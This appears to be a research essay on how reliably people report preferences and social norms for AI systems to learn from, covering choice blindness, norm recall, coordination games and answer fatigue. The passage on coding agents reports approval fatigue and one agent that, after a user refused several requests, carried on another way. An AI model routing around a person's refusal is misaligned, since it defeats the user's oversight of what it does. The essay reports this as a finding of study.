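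Weak preferences could still explain many of the missed swaps. Anthropic's researchers and its annotators agreed on only about 63% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, so many pairs were probably hard to choose between. Someone who finds two responses almost equally good has little reason to object if the other is swapped in. In the moral survey, people were more likely to correct a reversal if their rating had been more extreme. But they missed 31% of the reversals of ratings at the ends of the scale, so weak opinions probably don't explain all the misses there, unless many people give extreme ratings to questions they care little about.

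It is unclear whether people are better at noticing altered answers or choices when the matter concerns them personally. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which children noticed about 85% of swaps between familiar chocolate brands, and people caught almost all false entries about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. But *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found that personal relevance made no difference.

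Poor memory is another possible cause. People find unfamiliar faces hard to remember, and the differences between two unfamiliar chatbot responses may be no easier to remember. Memory cannot explain all of Wu's result, since 69 explanations contained details of the original choice. For the 71 vague ones, such as "Good response. I like it", we cannot tell whether the writer had forgotten the original response, hadn't read the new one or didn't care which was better.

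People may also trust the record more than their own memory. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues tested this in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, with 77 students who chose between faces on a computer. Partway through, some of them saw a fake Windows error, and an actor playing either a competent or an incompetent researcher came to fix it. At the next swap, 44% of the students who had met the incompetent researcher reported it, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of a group that saw no error. The groups had detected about equally many swaps before the error, and their confidence in their choices did not differ afterwards. The gap must therefore have come mainly from what the students thought of the experiment, since nothing suggests that their preferences had become stronger.

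The effect was short-lived, with no significant difference by the last swap, and it was much smaller in an online version with 442 people. It still matters for Wu's study, where participants read a plain statement that they had selected the response in front of them. Most people have noticed their own mistakes far more often than they have seen a website misreport what they clicked. Wu's experiment did not vary how trustworthy the site seemed, so it cannot show whether participants accepted the statement because they trusted the site or because they had no preference.

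Finally, people may notice a swap and keep quiet. The British Psychological Society put this objection to Johansson, who replied that interviews after the 2005 experiment had confirmed the effect was real. But in those interviews, only people who said they had noticed something got the chance to pick out the swapped pictures. Grassi and colleagues gave everyone that chance. In their first experiment, 41 people judged colour photographs and reported 56% of the swaps as they happened. Afterwards they correctly picked out 115 of the 138 swaps they had not reported. Most of the people who never spoke up had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight of those ten admitted giving reasons for a picture they knew they had not chosen.

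With unfamiliar faces, 23 other people later picked out only 20 of 68 unreported swaps, and they wrongly identified more of the unswapped pairs as swaps. Noticing a swap but not mentioning it therefore explains much less of the effect with faces than with photographs. In both experiments, participants' pupils widened more at unreported swaps than at unaltered choices. The researchers interpret this as conscious surprise, although pupils could also react to a mismatch that a person has not consciously noticed.

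Wu's participants were alone at their computers, so embarrassment in front of an experimenter is a less likely reason for not mentioning a swap. But Wu recruited only people with an approval rate of at least 95% on Prolific, and someone who depends on that rating may hesitate to write that they seem to have clicked the wrong response. If participants noticed a swap but didn't mention it, Wu counted them as having missed it.

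Missing a swap is therefore poor evidence that a person had no preference. It also doesn't show that the preference was robust, because people can come to like what they believe they chose. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) describe earlier experiments in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* in which participants liked the rejected option more within seconds of receiving it as their own choice. If the assistant reads a wrong entry back to Sam and he defends it, the conversation may change his preference as well as the record of it.

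### Can people say why they chose?

Asking Sam for his reasons helps only if he knows them. Psychologists have argued about whether people do since Nisbett and Wilson (1977) published *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their experiments, passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and explain their judgements with plausible theories about why anyone would judge that way.

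Smith and Miller (1978) objected in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* that this was an unfair test, because the effect of position emerges only from comparing many people's choices and no single shopper could see it. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can often say accurately what they are thinking about while they do a task, but are less reliable when they have to explain afterwards why they did it.

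Choice blindness lets researchers identify individuals who give false reasons, which the stockings experiment could not do. If a participant says she chose a woman for her dark hair, but the woman she chose was blonde, dark hair cannot have been the cause of her choice. Johansson and colleagues wondered whether this casts doubt on ordinary explanations too, since they sounded just the same as the false ones. But a person who invents a reason when misled may still give a true one when nobody has interfered. The participants who described their original choice despite the swap evidently remembered at least some of their reasons.

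How the question is asked also matters. Marchant and colleagues cite an experiment by Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) in which detection of swaps rose from 33% to 80% when an interviewer first helped participants recall how they had chosen. Such an interview may restore access to real reasons, or it may make people pay closer attention to the picture and remember it better. In either case, an assistant would do better to ask Sam what he considered when he answered than to show him a stored answer and ask him to justify it.

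### Would people do what they say they would?

People may remember a hypothetical choice correctly and explain it honestly, yet choose differently when the situation is real. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018, *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*) brought participants to a machine that was apparently about to give five mice a painful electric shock. Pressing a button would send the shock to a single mouse in another cage instead. No mouse received a shock, but the participants didn't know that. 84% of them pressed the button, while only 66% of a separate group who read about the same dilemma said they would.

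A system that learned from the hypothetical answers would predict the majority's choice correctly, but it would overestimate the share of people who refused (34% instead of 16%). It would also be poor at predicting who would refuse. The participants who faced the real mice had also answered hypothetical dilemmas, and those answers did not predict whether they pressed the button.

As with Ruth's alerts, the real choice may not reflect what people value, since some participants may have acted under pressure and regretted it. A developer has to decide whether the system should predict what people will do or follow what they endorse.

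## How well can people recall and report social norms?

When the assistant asks about norms rather than preferences, the tenants have to report on each other as well as themselves. They could forget a rule, confuse it with a habit, or misjudge what their flatmates think. If the assistant has just arrived in the flat and asks Marta, "What are the rules here?", her answer will depend on what comes to mind.

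### Listing rules from memory

In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) studied what comes to mind when people try to list norms. They showed each of 119 people photographs of four everyday places, from a set of eight that included a restaurant, a library and a beach. With each photograph, people read a sentence giving them a role there, such as farm worker. One group typed what they were supposed to do in each place, another what they were allowed to do, and a third what they were not allowed to do. Everyone had up to 60 seconds per scene. Two coders then merged answers with nearly the same meaning.

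People listed about six norms per scene. They came up with fewer prohibitions (4.95 on average) than prescriptions (6.37) or permissions (7.03). Lack of time doesn't explain the difference, because two-thirds of the answers came in the first 30 seconds and most people stopped before the one-minute limit. People also agreed less about prohibitions. Among the ten norms people named most often for a scene, an average of 37% of participants named each prescription and 27% named each prohibition.

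The negation in "not allowed" might have made that question harder, so Malle and colleagues repeated the experiment with the word "forbidden" and about 120 people per question. They found the same differences. Their explanation is that people entering a place need to know what to do there, so the place brings its prescriptions to mind. Remembering every ban on things they would never consider doing would waste effort. For example, a ban on nudity at a beach is worth remembering because some beaches allow it, but people at a beach don't think about the rule against murder because it applies at every beach.

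The wording of an open question also affects which norms people list. Everything people are supposed to do is also allowed, yet 37.5% of the most common prescriptions did not appear among the most common permissions for the same scene. If the assistant asks Ruth what is allowed in the flat and she doesn't mention taking out the bins, it can't infer from her answer whether taking them out is allowed or required.

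### Naming the action

In a second experiment, Malle and colleagues supplied the actions instead of asking people to list them. They analysed the answers of 322 people, who saw a scene and 14 actions, one after another, and pressed a key for yes or no. One group answered whether they were supposed to do each action there, another whether they were allowed to, and a third whether they were forbidden to. Seven of the actions came from the norms people had listed for that scene in the first experiment, and seven came from the lists for other scenes.

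| | Prescriptions | Permissions | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms listed from memory, per scene | 6.4 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Most common norms that appeared for only one scene | 88% | 83% | 49% |
| "Yes" to actions from this scene's list | 95% | 98% | 83% |
| "Yes" to actions from other scenes' lists | 51% | 65% | 68% |
| Time to say "yes", this scene's list | 1.09 s | 1.10 s | 1.52 s |
| Time to say "yes", other scenes' lists | 1.33 s | 1.32 s | 1.37 s |

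People accepted many more norms than they had listed. When asked whether a common prohibition applied, 83% said it did, but on average only about a quarter had thought of it unprompted. The 83% is probably a little high, because the researchers excluded 17 people who had said no to nearly all the actions that should have got a yes. Even so, if a person omits a rule when listing the rules of a place, that is poor evidence that the rule doesn't exist.

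But people did not recognise prohibitions quickly or selectively. They took over 0.4 seconds longer to accept a prohibition from the scene's own list than a prescription, and they also accepted 68% of the prohibitions from other scenes. To measure how well people told the two sets of actions apart, the researchers used an index from signal detection theory:

*d′* = *z*(share of "yes" to this scene's actions) − *z*(share of "yes" to other scenes' actions)

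*z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, and a *d′* of 0 means that people cannot tell the sets apart. For prohibitions, converting the shares in the table gives a *d′* of 0.95 − 0.47 = 0.48, close to the average of 0.50 that the researchers calculated from individual participants. The average for prescriptions was 1.44.

Malle and colleagues concluded that people have real difficulty telling which prohibitions belong to which place. The index cannot establish this, because it counts every yes to an action from another scene's list as a mistake, even though many prohibitions hold in several places. For example, a rule that people listed for the library may also apply in the boardroom, which would make yes the right answer. The slow responses are better evidence of difficulty. The negation in "not allowed" explains only part of the delay, since people also answered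 the "forbidden" question more slowly than any question about prescriptions or permissions.

If the assistant asks Marta for the rules of the flat, she might say that people take their shoes off, lock the door and wash up after cooking. She probably wouldn't mention that nobody may send the landlord pictures from the hall camera, because nobody has ever thought of doing it. If the assistant asks whether that is forbidden, she will probably say yes after a moment's thought. But she may also say yes to a ban that is common in other homes but that her flatmates never adopted, such as one on eating in the living room. Asking about specific actions would therefore help the assistant learn of bans that Marta left out, but it might also lead it to record some that don't exist.

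As with the rule about weeknight guests, the assistant could not learn much about bans by watching the tenants. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) suggests that an artificial agent compare what it is about to do with the prescriptions for its situation, and ask when none matches. The assistant would then ask the tenants about the landlord before sending the first picture. The tenants would also be most likely to think of a prohibition at that point, if Malle and colleagues are right that people retrieve a prohibition when they consider the prohibited action.

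### How strict is the rule?

An assistant also needs to know how much a rule matters. Suppose Marta has lost her key and is at the door at one in the morning. The assistant can wake Joel, which the tenants disapprove of, or unlock the door for a voice it can't identify, which they have forbidden. If it stored both as "not allowed", it has no basis for choosing.

English has many words for how strong a norm is, and *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (Malle, 2020) tested whether people agree on their order. In four studies, participants ranked or rated words by how strongly they prohibit an action (such as "discouraged", "unacceptable" and "barred") or prescribe one (such as "suggested" and "required"). In the last study, 190 people both ranked and rated eight words. On a scale from 1 to 11, the average ratings were a little over 4 for "frowned upon", 5.9 for "objectionable", 7.3 for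 "unacceptable", 9.5 for "barred" and 10.6 for "forbidden". Five words for prescriptions were also clearly distinct, from "suggested" (5.4) to "required" (10.3).

The average order was very stable, with a correlation of 0.98 between one group's average ranks and another group's average ratings. Individuals agreed less closely. In the last study, the intraclass correlation between two randomly chosen people was between 0.54 and 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement. So if Ruth calls late music "unacceptable" and Sam calls it "objectionable", they may have the same rule in mind.

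These results are about what words mean, so they do not show that Ruth would call late music "unacceptable" again next month. Ratings of particular acts may be less steady, because they depend on what people compare the act with. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* makes this argument about moral ratings on labelled scales, with the example of a dog that is big for a pet but not for a mammal. Ruth may rate loud music as a minor offence if the assistant has just asked her about break-ins, but as a serious one if it has just asked about unwashed cups. Malle found no such effect for the words themselves. Words that appeared in two different lists received nearly identical average ratings in both.

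### What people do and what they approve of

Malle, Bello and Scheutz point out that a habit most people share, such as putting milk in coffee, is a norm only if they also demand it of each other. But people seem to find it hard to keep habits and norms apart in their minds.

Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015), in *Bidirectional associations between descriptive and injunctive norms*, used an implicit association test, in which people sort words faster when categories they associate share a key. Participants strongly associated "common" with "moral". In further experiments, people inferred from how common a behaviour was that others ought to do it, and inferred the reverse as well. When recalling what they had learned about a norm, they often confused how common the behaviour was with whether people ought to do it. Figures on how common a behaviour was also influenced their own moral judgements,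 even when the figures came from another country.

In six experiments with 2,671 people, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) found that participants changed their beliefs about what others approve of after learning how common a behaviour was (*People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*). The word "normal" is similarly ambiguous. Bear and Knobe found in four studies that people's idea of what is normal combines the average with the ideal.

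People can often reasonably infer approval from behaviour, since people tend to avoid what their neighbours object to. But an assistant may count the same evidence twice. Suppose it tells Marta that the music has stopped by eleven on most nights, and a month later asks whether her flatmates think it should. She may remember the remark as being about their opinions and say yes. The assistant would then treat her answer as independent support for a pattern it had reported to her itself.

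People can also be wrong about how common a behaviour is. *Sentencing severity and social norms* reports that people believed, on average, that 84% of others illegally downloaded more software than they did. Across a whole population, the true average can't exceed 50%, because in any pair of people at most one downloads more than the other. Unless the respondents downloaded far less than most people, many of them must have overestimated how many others downloaded more than they did. Some may also have wanted to look better than average. How serious they considered their own downloading depended on where they believed they ranked, not on how much they downloaded.

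Pluralistic ignorance is a similar mistake, but about approval rather than behaviour, as in the flat where each tenant accepts weeknight guests and thinks the others object. A mistake about behaviour can lead to one about approval. Someone who believes that nearly everyone downloads illegally, and who infers approval from behaviour, will probably overestimate how many people approve.

### Paying people to give the same answer

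If a norm is something that people jointly recognise, a researcher can measure it by testing whether they can predict each other's answers. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) introduced a method for this. Participants read about a situation and rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The researchers then pick one action at random and pay a bonus to everyone whose rating matches the most common one in the session. Even participants who personally disagree with the norm therefore earn more by giving the rating that others are likely to give.

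Krupka and Weber tested the method on the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with a stranger who has no say. In the standard version, the first player starts with $10 and may give some away. In a second version, both players start with $5 and the first may give or take. Both versions allow the same final divisions. Each of the 199 raters judged one version, and the ratings differed between versions. When the first player ended with $8 and the second with $2, the most common rating was "somewhat inappropriate" if the first player had given $2 and "very inappropriate" if that player had taken $3.

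To find out whether the ratings could predict behaviour, Krupka and Weber assumed that people weigh money against appropriateness:

*u*(*a*) = *V*(π(*a*)) + γ*N*(*a*)

Here π(*a*) is the money a player gets from action *a*, *V* is the value the player puts on that money, *N*(*a*) is the average rating on a scale from −1 to 1, and γ is how much the player cares about the norm. Separate groups then made the decisions for real money. Their choices suggested they would give up roughly $5 to do something socially appropriate rather than inappropriate, and this figure was fairly constant across several experiments. The ratings therefore reflect something that affects what people do.

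The method measures what people expect others to say, and it depends on the norm being the easiest answer to agree on. Participants would all earn the bonus if everyone chose "very appropriate" for every action, so without a clear norm they may settle on some other obvious answer. The method does not measure what people privately think. The four tenants would all rate weeknight guests as inappropriate and collect the bonus, although none of them minds guests. In a group of four, a two-two split also leaves no most common answer to match.

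Many people also misunderstand the task when asked to match other participants' ratings. *Measuring social norm variation across contexts* (Huffman, Kohno and colleagues, 2025) repeated the dictator-game ratings with 751 Americans and compared several ways of asking. Nearly half of those who had to match other participants failed a question about the instructions at first, compared with fewer than 10% of those who gave their own judgement of what is socially appropriate. Paying for matches made no significant difference to the ratings.

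People rated taking as less appropriate than giving under every method, but the size of the gap varied. On the scale from −1 to 1, it was 0.22 with the paid matching task and 0.43 when people gave their own judgement. Huffman and colleagues suspect the gap is smaller in the matching task because people who are unsure what others will guess rely on the final amounts, which are the same in the giving and taking versions. Nobody knows the true size of the gap, so the larger estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. The researchers also used each set of ratings to predict the choices of 106 students from the original experiment. The direct judgements predicted best, but their lead over the paid matching task was under two points on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit, and statisticians usually consider a difference that small weak evidence. Aycinena and colleagues had found that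 the matching task predicted best in other variants of the game.

The dictator game is also an easy case for direct judgements, because people's own views of it are probably close to the shared view. Huffman and colleagues warn that on controversial subjects, people may report their personal opinion as the norm or give the answer that makes them look good.

### Comparing reports with guidebooks

In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) studied tipping and punctuality because travel and business guides already describe these norms country by country. They analyzed responses from 155 students at an American business school, 46 of whom were born abroad. The students rated possible tips on a $10 lunch and possible arrival times for a meeting in the library. They did this once to match the ratings of another student at the university, once to match those of someone born in the same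 country, and once to give their own view.

The answers changed with the group students had to match. When students from countries with lower tips than the United States were matching fellow students, the tip they considered most appropriate was about three percentage points higher than when they were matching people from home. Foreign-born students personally preferred a slightly lower tip (15.6%) than they expected the university to favour (16.6%), so they could tell the local norm from their own view. Students' guesses about tipping in their home country had a correlation of 0.40 with the guidebook figures. For punctuality, the correlation was only 0.15, which could be due to chance.

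The students' reports matched the guidebooks much less closely on the size of tips than on which groups tip more. For the 42 students from low-tipping countries, the guidebook figures average about 3.5%, while the tips they rated most appropriate for people from home averaged roughly 13.5%. Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Krupka and colleagues averaged all the tips to which a student gave their highest rating, and a generous tip can be perfectly appropriate in a country where nobody expects one. Some of the guidebooks were also old, and years in the United States may have affected what students remembered of home. The study is good evidence that people know norms differ between groups and in which direction, but weaker evidence that they can report the amounts accurately.

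Joel may have had a similar problem when he kept reporting the ten o'clock rule of his previous flat. He knew a real norm but applied it to the wrong group. Asking him "What would the four of you say about music after ten?" would be better than asking "When does music have to stop?"

### Would the same person report the same norm again?

A group's average ratings can stay much the same for years. Krupka and Weber found virtually no difference between sessions they ran years apart in Pittsburgh and Michigan. Huffman and colleagues used the paid matching task about a decade after the original study was published, and only 3 of their 22 average ratings differed significantly from the originals. About one would have differed by chance. In *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015) found that ratings also didn't depend on whether the rater was the player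 who divides the money, the one who receives it or an outsider.

But these comparisons involve different people, so they don't measure test-retest reliability. An average can stay the same while individuals change their answers. If 60 out of 100 people say an action is allowed, 40 of them could switch to no while the 40 who said no switch to yes, and the total would still be 60. This may not matter when a researcher is describing a country, but each person's answer matters when an assistant serves four tenants.

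Malle wrote in 2020 that nobody knew how consistently people use words for norm strength over time. He argued that people should be at least as consistent with themselves as they are with each other, because people who contradicted themselves at random could not agree closely with anyone else. By that reasoning, the agreement of 0.54 to 0.69 between two people is a minimum for one person asked twice. The argument is sound for random errors, but it applies only to how people order the words and sets no minimum for how consistently they report the norms of a particular household.

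The form of the question probably matters too. In the listing task, only 30% to 75% of participants gave each of the five most common prescriptions and permissions for a scene, although nearly everyone accepted such norms when someone named them. A person's list may well vary in the same way from day to day. If Marta mentions shoes in March and leaves them out in April, she may simply have thought of other rules first.

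## What does being asked many times do to the answers?

If the assistant asks Marta for the rules of the flat every month, the repetition may change her answers. She may get bored and reply without thinking, she may still be thinking about an earlier question, or answering so often may help her make up her mind. The assistant should give her later answers less weight if she has stopped paying attention, and more weight if she has worked out what she thinks.

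### Answers that are good enough

To answer a question properly, people have to understand it, search their memory, weigh what they find and pick a response. Krosnick argued in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991) that when this would take a lot of effort, some people settle for an answer that is merely satisfactory. Survey researchers call this satisficing. In its mild form, people go through all the steps less carefully and give the first answer that seems acceptable. In its extreme form, they skip the searching and weighing, and agree with whatever the question asserts, rate everything the same or say they don't know.

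Suppose the assistant asks Sam whether guests may see the pictures from the hall camera. If he is tired of questions, he might think only of friends who come to dinner and say yes, forgetting that the plumber would count as a guest too. Or he might say yes without thinking about the camera at all, because he said yes to the last six questions.

Such shortcuts can do more harm than random errors if each person keeps using the same one. According to *Satisficing*, an early paper on the subject, they can badly distort correlations between answers. For example, if some tired respondents rate every statement a two and others rate every statement a five, unrelated statements will appear correlated.

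### Thirty choices in a row

Survey-takers do not seem to tire quickly of making choices. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, cite earlier experiments in which the mental burden hardly grew with the number of choices. In one set of experiments, 4,921 people from an online marketplace for small tasks each chose 30 times between two hypothetical presidential candidates. The descriptions always included the candidates' party and education, plus 2 to 18 other features. If people had started choosing at random, party and education would have affected their choices less.

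| Effect on a candidate's chance of being chosen | 1st choice | 2nd choice | 30th choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 18.6 points | 15.2 points | 14.0 points |
| Party | 26.3 points | 23.8 points | 23.3 points |

If people choose at random on some share of trials, every effect shrinks by that share. An extra 2% to 8% of random choices would therefore produce the decline seen between the second choice and the thirtieth. The effects fell more between the first choice and the second than over the next 28.

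The effect of party would also have stayed intact if tired people had kept choosing by party and ignored everything else, but the effects of other features, such as the candidates' age and policy positions, held up too. A second sample of 1,613 people from a commercial panel gave similar results. Still, the participants were paid and mostly experienced survey-takers, and their 30 choices were half the 60 that participants in the kidney study made each day.

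Steady attention does not guarantee reliable answers, though. Clayton and colleagues ran 13 surveys with 9,472 people and found that respondents who saw the same choice twice, moments apart, picked the same option only about 75% of the time. Even highly attentive respondents made many errors. If every answer had the same chance of being wrong, that chance would have to be about 15% for two answers to disagree a quarter of the time. That 15% is close to the 14% instability on the divisive kidney pairs, although the choices were different and had not been selected for being divisive. People can evidently contradict themselves this often without several days of tiredness, forgetting or new experience between answers.

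The quality of annotations may fall the longer people label data. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) follows three people who labelled texts in successive batches. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the sixth and seventh. The increase was consistent for two of the annotators, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches where their runs of five or more identical labels became common. The paper treats long runs as a sign that annotators were working on autopilot.

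But a change in the texts could also lengthen the runs of identical labels. If three labels were equally common and appeared in random order, runs would average 1.5 labels. If one label rose to 60% and the others fell to 20% each, the average would be about 1.8, even if the annotators were fully attentive. An uneven mix of labels can also lower agreement scores that correct for chance. With three annotators, the pattern is a reason to look for fatigue, but it doesn't establish how much fatigue affects labels in general.

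### When an AI system keeps asking for permission

People who use coding agents, language models that write software and run commands, may answer dozens of questions in an afternoon. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. This rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. They may read plans more carefully than commands, or the plans may be wrong more often.

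A more informative test is whether people refuse a request they should refuse. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

These testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most requests with an automatic check. It doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session. If it didn't, the testers who saw it after 50 requests may have included more people who clicked through everything quickly, in which case the drop from 17% to 5% would overstate how much each person's attention declined.

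Anthropic reports that 62% of users have switched off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can delete files or change settings. An AI system could easily mistake this for trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent carried on another way, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was keeping to the limit. Someone who has had that experience has little reason to think hard about the next request.

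Careful reviewers don't check everything equally closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than the others. Knowing about the risk evidently didn't make them check every request, although people who use agents heavily may have heard of more incidents.

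It was hard to tell which respondents to this survey were paying attention. Wu and colleagues recruited partly through social media and referrals, and 379 of the responses they got this way passed a first screening that included attention checks. They then excluded 251 of these because the respondents had finished in under 13 minutes, although the survey should have taken 20 to 30. Some of the 251 were probably satisficing, and others may have been bots or people who only wanted the six-dollar reward.

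### Does inattention explain the changed answers?

If tired people sometimes choose at random, that might account for the instability in the kidney studies. Suppose participants did so on a fixed share λ of trials and gave their usual answer on the rest. Half of the random choices would match the usual answer anyway, so

response stability = 1 − λ/2

Lapses of attention that affect all pairs equally can explain only about one of the 14 percentage points of instability on the divisive pairs. For lapses alone to reduce stability to 86%, participants would have had to choose at random on 28% of trials. Someone who isn't looking at the screen can't tell an easy pair from a hard one, so stability would have fallen just as much on the obvious pairs. But participants were at least 99% stable on those, so they chose at random on at most 2% of trials.

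Before calculating these figures, Boerstler and colleagues dropped every session in which a participant failed an attention check. Each session had two checks, in which a transplant would supposedly shorten one patient's life. If lapses were spread evenly over the two weeks, most would have stayed in the data, because someone who chose at random on 28% of trials would fail at least one check in only about 26% of sessions. If lapses were concentrated on a few bad days, however, the checks would have removed many of them, and the results would describe people on their more attentive days.

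Participants might also have looked at every pair, but only briefly. Someone who looks at a single feature will usually get an obvious pair right, because nearly any feature leads to the same answer. On a divisive pair, the answer depends on which feature they notice. Brief attention could therefore have little effect on answers to the obvious pairs.

The pairs allow a rough test of this idea. In one divisive pair, three features favoured the first patient (years of life gained, dependents and weight) and two favoured the second (time on the waiting list and working hours). Suppose a participant who usually chose the first patient relied on one randomly selected feature on 35% of trials. This participant would switch on 0.35 × 2/5 = 14% of trials, as often as people actually did. In one of the obvious pairs, only working hours favoured the other patient, so the same participant would switch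 on 0.35 × 1/5 = 7% of trials, but people actually switched on 1%.

So participants were probably not noticing features at random. They may have glanced only at the features they cared about, and few seem to have cared much about ten extra hours of work. This explanation fits the figures, but it is hard to distinguish from real uncertainty about which of two important features should decide the answer.

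Participants don't appear to have been rushing, since they took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. When Boerstler and colleagues looked only at answers that took at least nine seconds, stability was 92%, compared with 93% for all repeated pairs. In the larger kidney study, Keswani and colleagues also found somewhat less stability among people who took longer. A slow answer may come from careful thought or from checking a phone, so these times are stronger evidence against haste than against distraction.

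### What the previous question leaves behind

Even an attentive person may answer a question differently because of the questions before it, which is called an order effect. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides answering into four stages: interpreting the question, retrieving relevant beliefs and feelings, using them to make a judgement, and reporting it. An earlier question can interfere at any of these stages.

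Suppose the assistant asks Ruth about burglaries and then whether the hall camera is all right. She may take the second question to be about security rather than privacy. Even if she understands it is about privacy, last year's break-in next door may come to mind before the landlord does. The camera may also seem a minor nuisance compared with a burglary. And if she has just said the flat needs better protection, she may feel that objecting to the camera would contradict that.

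Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued that most people answer political questions with whatever ideas are at the top of their heads, and doubted that surveys passively measure existing opinions. If people answer questions about their home in the same way, the question an assistant asks first can influence the answers that follow. Ruth could then give the same answer about the camera every month because the assistant always mentions burglaries before asking. If the assistant changed the order, her answer would change even though her views had not.

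The wish to appear consistent can also make people seem steadier than they are. A participant in the kidney study who recognised a pair despite the shuffled layout might have repeated the earlier answer just to be consistent, so the measured stability is, if anything, too high. But this wish may not be very strong in anonymous surveys. When Clayton and colleagues' respondents saw the same choice again within moments, they still changed their answer a quarter of the time.

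### Does choosing change what people like?

When people choose between two things they rated about equally, they often rate the chosen one higher afterwards and the rejected one lower. Brehm reported this in 1956, and many psychologists took it as evidence that choosing changes preferences. This may happen because people want to feel that they chose well, or because they dwell on the good points of what they picked.

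Chen and Risen (2010) objected that the pattern can appear even if preferences never change. Suppose Sam likes green tea at 7 out of 10 and mint tea at 5, but his ratings vary from day to day, and on Monday he gives both a 6. If he then chooses between them, he will probably take the green tea, because he likes it more. When he rates them again on Tuesday, his ratings will tend towards 7 and 5. A researcher would see the ratings move about two points apart after the choice, but the choice only revealed a difference that the first ratings had missed.

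Researchers can answer the objection by having a comparison group rate everything twice before choosing. Noisy ratings should produce the same apparent shift in that group, so only a larger shift among people who chose between the two rounds of rating counts as evidence that choosing changes preferences. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled experiments with such controls and concluded that it does.

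Choice-blindness experiments provide separate support. Taya and colleagues described experiments in which people came to like a rejected option more after being given it as if they had chosen it. Chen and Risen's argument predicts the opposite, because people's real choices had indicated that they preferred the other option.

If Sam picks one of two alarm tones, he may prefer it next month partly because he picked it. The assistant should keep playing it, since he now likes it better, but his later answers aren't fresh evidence that he had always preferred it.

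### Practice can settle an answer

Choosing repeatedly may also help people discover or decide what matters to them. In the larger kidney study, the participants who answered most consistently relied on fewer features in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues consider two explanations. Tired participants may have saved effort by concentrating on the features they cared about most. Or participants may have worked out their priorities as they went, an idea for which the researchers cite Hoeffler and Ariely (1999).

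Which sessions an AI system should learn from depends on why participants simplified their choices. If they were tired, it should use the early sessions, when they still considered everything on the screen, but if they had settled their priorities, it should use the later ones. The choices look the same either way, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to know people's reasons.

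Sessions lasted about 22 minutes and were nearly two days apart, so tiredness from one session should have worn off before the next. If participants began each session with the simpler rule they had used at the end of the last one, ordinary fatigue would be an unlikely cause, though boredom with the whole study could still be one. Keswani and colleagues used data from whole sessions to estimate how many features people used, so their estimates cannot separate the beginning of a session from its end.

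Practice may also have made people's answers to the trolley-style dilemmas steadier. Their ratings matched more closely between the second and third sessions than between the first two, perhaps because they had already thought about the dilemmas once. But some participants missed the third session, and those who stayed may have been more conscientious from the start.

An answer that has become consistent through practice may not apply in other contexts. Amir and Levav (2008) studied the instability of preferences that people learn in a particular context. After twenty questions about weeknight guests, Sam may have found a quick rule, such as saying yes unless Joel has an early shift. His answers will then be very consistent, but the assistant still won't know what he would say about a guest who wants to stay for two weeks in August, and Sam may not know either.

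### Feedback and the state of the rater

AI systems that ask questions usually also respond to the answers. Boerstler and colleagues cite an experiment by Chan and colleagues (2020) in which people's kidney judgements varied with the feedback they received and its supposed source. The feedback was random, but some participants believed that an AI system had assessed their decisions. Random feedback could not have taught them anything about kidney patients or their own priorities, so any effect it had was an influence on their answers rather than useful practice. Chan and colleagues found only some evidence of such an effect, so it should be tested again before anyone assumes that every remark from an AI system changes people's minds.

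Annotators' working conditions might also influence their preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that annotators under sustained strain, for instance from reading about abuse or suicide day after day, may come to favour responses that immediately comfort and validate the user. This shift would always favour the same kind of response, so unlike random errors, it would not cancel out.

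They describe the shift with a simple model. Let *p*₀ be the probability that annotators prefer a comforting response under normal conditions. If a share *f* of the comparisons comes from annotators under strain, and strain raises the probability by δ, the data will show a preference of

*p* = *p*₀ + *f*δ

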